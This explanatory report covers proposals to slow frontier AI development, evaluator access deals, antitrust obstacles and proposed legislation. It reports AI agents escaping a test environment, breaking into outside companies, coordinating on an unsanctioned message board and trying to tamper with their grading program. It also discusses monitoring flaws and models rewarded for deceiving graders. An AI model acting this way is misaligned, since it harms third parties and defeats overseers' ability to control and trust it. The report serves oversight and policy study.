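# Three-stage plans for slowing frontier AI development, and the part China's progress plays in them

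## What the three-stage plan proposes and what prompted it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Companies doing this work include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance in China. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a plan in three stages, which he calls steps: outside evaluators with a standing place inside each company, common limits for companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

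Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, known as compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Compute is also one way to define the frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) places it at training runs that are larger than any before them, at that time about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that could produce systems dangerous to national or international security. Training produces a set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a thief who copies them gets the result of all that training. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights.

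Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, and it is "full" when no human takes part. People at Anthropic use the term for both the full and the partial kind. In June 2026, the company's *When AI builds itself* defined it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and added that nobody had achieved this yet. Three months later, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, but he meant the partial kind, with humans still involved.

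Pacing means slowing how fast AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up, while development continues. A pause stops the development of more capable models for a fixed or open-ended period.

### From a pause to pacing

The best-known early proposal was for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, signed along with hundreds of others, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement from Mila, the institute he founded. The organisers said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to ban AI research in general or products already on the market.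 The labs carried on, and six months later MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) noted that the pause "didn't happen, obviously".

Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because nobody could have said how to use the extra time. Models then could not work as agents, completing long tasks coherently on their own, and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying alignment (how to make a model's goals and conduct match its developers' intentions) on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can examine. His argument is fair for laboratory research but weaker for institutions. Governments needed decades to develop ways to verify arms treaties, as Anthropic's June paper observes, so starting on the equivalent for AI in 2023 would have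 been useful whatever models could do then.

That June paper, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, contains most of the public evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI development inside one company. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

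Anthropic repeats a more controlled test with each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. That task is well specified, and the evidence is more mixed on how well models choose which tasks are worth doing. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked various models for a better next step. A separate Claude acting as judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model of the previous November. When the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

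These are a company's figures about its own product, and faster coding does not speed up overall progress by the same amount. Favaro and Clark report that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because the models now produce more than people can read. Still, they think it likely that AI development will become substantially automated, with humans setting the direction, and they want the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing it. They say that several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. If one lab paused alone, they argue, it would do little except change which lab is in the lead. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that their paper never mentions China, which he considers perhaps the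 greatest single barrier to any such arrangement.

The discussion became much less hypothetical on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents had used an unsanctioned shared message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They had only six days on OpenAI's premises, but theirs is an outside account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, and he told a podcast that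 the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might produce systems too capable for anyone to understand or control, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts this among the letter's main strengths, since people could sign it without believing it was time to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who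 had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Micah Carroll of OpenAI went further than the letter, writing that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague at OpenAI signed but said they opposed stopping.

Andrew Trask compared early signatures with LinkedIn headcounts and, in figures Mowshowitz reproduces, counted 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8 per cent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 at Google and its lab DeepMind (1.9 per cent). The letter is therefore poor evidence of what the average employee thinks, but much better evidence of what the people in charge of the research think. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and DeepMind's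 head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the text as companies. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent.

The choice of "pacing" over "pause" helped to gather those names, but it made the demand harder to define. The 2023 letter set a threshold (GPT-4) and a duration (six months), whereas pacing the frontier requires some way to measure how fast it is moving. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause".

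### Why Amodei now wants to slow down

In September Amodei went beyond the letter he had signed and asked for the slowing itself. He gives two reasons.

One reason is speed. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because models have become good at helping to build their successors, and that this could outrun developers' ability to understand and control what they make. The June figures are broadly consistent with his claim, but Anthropic published them too early to show a change that began in the summer. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* makes a similar but milder claim. It refers to early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems and predicts that this will sharpen competition among developers and among nations.

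The other reason is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei stresses that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to get into the program that was grading them. He argues that the damage was small because the agents' abilities were limited, and that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have done catastrophic harm. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm might seize the whole internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He words this as a worry, and the dates deserve no more confidence than that. It is easier to accept that the harm could grow, because the agents would only need to become more capable, not behave differently. He adds that similar, less severe incidents have occurred at other companies, including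 his own.

Amodei is not a disinterested party. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and that it is preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may well like rules that hold everyone to the same speed. But the concern is not unique to Anthropic. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who wrote days before the essay appeared that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

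### The three stages

The first stage of Amodei's plan is embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside body such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process behind them. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic has committed to this stage without waiting for others. The commitment does not slow development by itself, but is meant to let outsiders check whether any later promise to slow down is kept.

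In the stage Amodei calls democratic coordination, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Parts of this need government support because competitors who agree to hold back a product run into legal trouble. Amodei's second essay on the subject, from November, sets out five principles for legislation (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

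Global coordination is the most ambitious and most heavily qualified part of the plan. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments where possible, paying close attention to how hard it is to verify compliance. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, describes options ranging from bans on particular dangerous uses to limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a broad limit on the overall rate of development would be much harder to achieve, because each side could gain so much by cheating.

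Amodei writes that the stages need not come strictly in order and that some may prove much harder than others. Talks with Beijing could therefore begin before American companies had agreed on anything among themselves.

According to the Indian Express, Amodei wants the extra time for alignment work, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), longer testing, and what he calls operational excellence. He also wants time for public deliberation about how society uses the technology. He believes that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it for alignment, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that this is nearly enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues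 that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China from there. In the November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". No one has shown how long alignment will take, so both estimates rest largely on judgement.

### The rival who does not slow down

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, so even a slowdown of a year or two depends on the size of that lead. If they slow by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead. He considers this a grave danger because those projects would run the alignment risks that he credits American companies with preventing, and because success would put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts more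 of this than he demonstrates, and asks what exactly China would be leading in, by how much and for how long.

Kumari, drawing on reporting in Fortune, says the United States leads China by a matter of months. That lead is too short to cover a two-year delay unless it grows or China slows down too. Amodei therefore wants to widen it by restricting China's access to advanced chips and stopping the theft and copying of American models. His plan would require the United States to slow down and get further ahead at the same time. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, says his essay leaves this tension unresolved.

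The companies face the same difficulty among themselves. Axios calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might be better off slowing down together, but each has reason to keep going whatever the others do. The US government could solve this among American companies by binding them all to one rule, but nobody has that authority over both Washington and Beijing. That leaves the question of how one side can slow down if its rival does not.

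## Stage one: outside evaluators working inside AI companies

The first stage of Amodei's plan avoids the problem of a rival that keeps developing AI while others slow down, because companies continue training models as before, but with outside evaluators who know what they are doing.

Outside testing has usually been much more limited than that. In June, METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI provided remote access to the finished model, a version without guardrails, and the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results. Tests like these can show what a finished model does when tested, but they reveal little about how training produced that behaviour, what the model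 does in daily use inside the company, or whether the company keeps to its own safety rules.

### What an embedded evaluator does

Before outside evaluators start work inside a company, the two sides agree on which questions the evaluators will ask and which models, records and people they may consult. Six METR employees now have company hardware and office space at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

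The last exception could matter to evaluators because some architectures might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down where a monitor can read it. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and labs told Reuters that disputes arise because information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

Evaluators inside a company study how a model was trained as well as the finished model. Training produces checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points), records of what the model did and which behaviour was rewarded, and reports from the systems that monitor it. An evaluator might discover from these that training rewarded a model for deceiving its graders, even if the final version behaves well in tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of this kind,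 which Apollo is now conducting at OpenAI. Its team will examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them, and whether tests can provoke them into trying. It will also look for attempts during internal use, and examine whether anyone monitoring the models could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Evaluators give their findings to the company, and their contract determines how much the public sees. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week trial to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently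 disclose that it had done so. METR has better terms at Anthropic, which cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

An evaluator who finds a problem can publish it but cannot order the company to fix it. After the summer trial, OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little information about the overall level of risk. METR could not reject the report.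 It reviewed the same section of the next one in November.

### Why the later stages depend on it

Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of any commitment to pacing. Suppose two companies agree not to use a new model to help build its successor until the model has gone through three months of testing. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not how its researchers use it before then. Each company would have to take the other's word, and a company that suspected cheating would have a reason to cheat too. An evaluator with access to the training records and internal tools could check whether both were keeping the agreement. Evaluators could also check whether a company was keeping to a limit on the size of training runs, or a promise to stop a run when certain warning signs appear.

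Training continues during this stage, so a company that takes it alone gives a Chinese competitor almost no advantage. The work takes staff time and may cause some embarrassment. The main danger is a leak. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A small nonprofit that knows the secrets of several frontier companies is an obvious target for spies, so some of the companies' caution is reasonable. In the summer trial at OpenAI, the researchers had escorts and used company devices that never left the building.

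Because evaluators require little from companies, companies can also easily offer them in place of a slowdown. According to CNA, AI companies pitch evaluators as a guardrail that lets development continue at full speed, whereas Amodei sees them as groundwork for later limits. A company could sincerely support the first stage and never agree to the second. Evaluators in San Francisco also learn nothing about laboratories in Beijing or Hangzhou, and verification between countries is a separate and harder problem.

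### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke days later of "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who say that both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

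The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty was an odd choice if the aim was an independent evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

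The arrangement with METR followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Anthropic is building three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The top tier adds employee-like access, and only METR has it.

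OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a separate task. The table draws on accounts by Apollo Research, Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) and Mother Jones (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms and limits |
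|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One run only; a broader assessment of monitoring still awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
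| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Mowshowitz approves of all four choices and is glad the work is happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it. But he says it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious shortfall for the three-stage plan, because later promises to slow down would depend on that check. A review of OpenAI's alignment tests would give competitors little evidence of whether it was keeping such a promise.

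Apollo's contract also bars its team from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a protection, but readers still would not learn what the employee had said.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers this autumn, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. That fear would make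 interviews less useful, whoever is right about the dismissals. In October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

OpenAI defends the programme as a first phase in a field that has no standard rules yet. It says its procedures balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and it intends to give Transluce broader access in a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It also presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI does not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, is harsher and objects that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

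In his response to Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz writes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is giving the full employee-like access it promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Anthropic's arrangement with METR still comes much closer to the original idea.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Anthropic's October update repeats Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors. The comparison describes the daily work well, because both groups work on site, read internal documents and look for problems before they harm the public.

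The comparison with bank examiners fails when the evaluator and the company disagree. An American bank cannot turn its examiners away or replace them with others it prefers. The law entitles them to see the bank's records, and their agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. METR has no such rights or powers. Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential, METR can publish its own. But publicity is its only sanction, so a dispute over redactions matters far more at Anthropic than it would at a bank.

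Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank regulators have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties. He thinks invited monitoring is closer to the role of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. He proposes holding AI companies liable when their products hack somebody and enforcing the rules strictly, so that the companies slow themselves down to avoid ruinous fines.

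Karpf is right about the penalties, but Enron is an awkward example for him. The law already required Enron to have an outside audit, which failed partly because Enron chose its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and also paid it large consulting fees. A legal duty to admit evaluators would therefore not be enough if companies could still pick and pay them. On this point, Faculty resembles Arthur Andersen more than METR does.

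Amodei does not claim that the voluntary version is enough. His September essay calls on governments to require the same of other frontier companies, and his five principles for legislation include employee-like access for evaluators. Evaluators who have no power to act on their findings can still supply facts to people who do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says showed a "loss of control". Published evaluations could become evidence in such cases, which also gives companies a reason to restrict what evaluators see.

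### A handful of evaluators

METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it investigated the Hugging Face attack. ChinaTalk refers to its "monopoly on trust". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges wrote this a month before the terms came out. METR's unfavourable review in May suggests that social ties have not made it timid. The right to publish without a veto also answers part of the criticism, but Anthropic still decides whether METR stays.

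The small number of evaluators is a more immediate limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their capacity keeping up with its documents. The Hugging Face investigation supports his view. Its three investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

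More money and more organisations would help. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Anthropic is in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face. But to protect trade secrets, the labs have considered barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Because few people are qualified, such a rule could leave some companies without experienced evaluators. It would also make it harder for any one team to compare what rival companies are doing, which an agreement to slow down together would require.

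## Stage two: common limits among companies in democratic countries

Before embedded evaluators can check whether companies are keeping a promise to slow down, the companies have to make one, and in stage two they would make it together.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such a deal, describes terms they might agree to. One option is a capability checkpoint. Once a model can do something dangerous, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate, its developer would have to meet agreed alignment standards before developing or deploying it further. Companies could also limit the compute they use for training, how they structure training runs, or their use of AI models to build better ones.

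Amodei prefers legislation to an agreement among companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes his September essay, which calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace AI because it also covers those that would not cooperate voluntarily. But laws take time, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime. This interim step creates most of the legal problems.

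### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever their effects, including price fixing and bare agreements among competitors to restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

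Holland & Knight thinks a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, and that the companies would then be unlikely to successfully defend it on safety grounds. They would be in a much better legal position if they agreed to invest jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable.

The firm cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court case that shows how hard the safety argument is to make. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. Amodei's case for pacing is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument, since he thinks competition leads companies to build unsafe models.

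Antitrust lawyers disagree about how serious the problem is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He also thinks the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them, because it allows restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have made their own legal position harder by talking about slowing down. They could have announced joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect.

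Clubic describes how carmakers collaborated on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A common AI safety standard could create the same problem if companies treated it as a ceiling. A US antitrust waiver would also not be enough for companies that sell in Europe, because the Commission enforces the EU's own competition law.

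In the United States, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have already filed a proposed class action against the companies behind these products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They say that an agreed slowdown reduces the value of what they pay for, and that the coordination dates to the July pacing statement. They would have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Public support for the same idea is weak evidence of that, though a signed pacing agreement would be very good evidence.

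### What a waiver or a statute would change

In September, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the request as permission for rival labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

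Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the form of antitrust protection matters. An exemption takes the conduct it covers outside antitrust law, but only Congress can create a new statutory one. A safe harbour protects companies that meet certain conditions. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives partial protection to rivals who do research together, but under a pacing agreement they would agree to do less research. Guidance is the weakest option, because it only tells companies what the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) intend to prosecute. A judge may find it persuasive, but customers and state governments can still sue.

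The agencies published guidance of this kind in 2014 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. It would be a good model for exchanging warnings about dangerous model behaviour, but it contains little about agreeing how fast to build models. Companies now lack even general guidance. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

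Current and former officials have been unenthusiastic about a waiver. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could talk about safety without a waiver.

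They are probably right that labs can compare test results and report incidents to each other under existing law, if the labs are careful about what else they share. But none of these statements makes a joint limit on training legal, so the waiver's critics and supporters are partly arguing about different things.

A law that imposed the limit directly would avoid most of this. If Congress ordered every frontier company to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, each could comply without making an agreement with a rival. The companies could also lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has long held that antitrust law does not forbid competitors from jointly petitioning the government.

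### The five principles for legislation

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines such a law in five principles.

The first would require companies to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, whereas existing rules concentrate on models that companies sell. Including internal use makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, in which most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists alignment, monitoring and security as the subjects of the assessment. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly, but could show sensitive material to evaluators or regulators without publishing it, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

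Mowshowitz supports independently audited risk reports but doubts that a law could define them in a way that reluctant companies couldn't easily game. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's transparency law, and has a separate policy that it follows in practice.

The next step is testing and auditing. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. If they found the risk unacceptable, the government could block the model's release, training or internal use, subject to a defined administrative process. This goes further than Amodei's June proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they fly, and asked for a power to block deployment, with protection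 against political favouritism. That protection is even more important if officials can also stop a company from training models.

Testing AI models is harder than the comparison with aircraft suggests, because inspectors understand well why planes crash. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. According to Common Dreams, they fear that companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". This uncertainty about danger is a serious problem for any rule that depends on judging models one at a time, including the capability thresholds in Amodei's fifth principle.

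The third principle would make the embedded evaluators of stage one compulsory. The fourth is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Amodei suggests using a waiting period. The fifth, which he calls pacing the frontier, would stop companies from training or deploying models that cross specified capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. For example, a law might bar a company from training a model capable of sustained cyberattacks until it can protect the weights from a foreign intelligence service.

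Such a law might cover the same companies as Anthropic's legislative framework from June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the responsible agency about serious security incidents within 15 days.

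Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states could pass stricter rules in most areas. Under his proposal, a company that complied with the law could still be sued for harm caused by its negligence. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points, but thinks Amodei's first two principles still need some way to force an unwilling company to act.

### How the waiting period works

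The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei thinks full recursive self-improvement could soon become possible. Under a waiting period, a company could not immediately use a newly trained frontier model to make future models more capable. People would have some time to study the new model before it influenced the next one.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier, and may lengthen it over time. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days for new frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. A qualified agency could extend the wait under the proposed law, according to Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts commentary from elsewhere.

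Anthropic's rule exempts work on security, alignment and safety once the company has cleared the model for internal use. This gives safety researchers a temporary advantage, because they can use the best model while their colleagues in capabilities research cannot. But much research advances both safety and capabilities. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its training data and reinforcement learning environments to make models better aligned. These changes could easily make models more capable as well.

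Suppose a company trains a new leading model every 120 days. If its capabilities researchers must wait 14 days to use each new model, they work with the older one for about 12 per cent of the cycle. A wait of 60 to 90 days raises that share to between 50 and 75 per cent. The next model is delayed by less than the length of the wait, because the researchers keep running experiments and the older model keeps writing code for them. The company loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given them.

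In a simple case, if research with the older model goes at a fraction *s* of the speed possible with the new one, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by *w* × (1 − *s*) days. The table gives the result for two values of *s*. Its last column shows how many generations a company could get through in a year if every model had to finish its wait before helping to build the next.

| Waiting period | Share of a 120-day cycle | Delay if the older model allows 80% of the speed | Delay if it allows 50% | Most generations in a year |
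|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 3 days | 7 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 50% | 12 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 75% | 18 days | 45 days | 4 |

The 50 per cent column probably overstates the delay at present. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That gain comes from all the company's use of AI, so the step from one model to the next should account for only part of it. The calculation also assumes that a better model would speed up the whole cycle, but a large training run takes weeks whichever model the researchers use.

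Nobody knows how the gap between successive models will change. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, point out that a shortage of compute or diminishing returns to research could keep AI improving at its current rate even as models take over more of the work. A waiting period would then cause very little delay. They also cannot rule out that automated research would produce weekly or even daily jumps as large as Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills alarmed governments in 2026. If a new model made research ten times as fast, a 60-day wait would delay its successor by 54 days. This makes the rule useful, since the delay grows with the speedup from AI.

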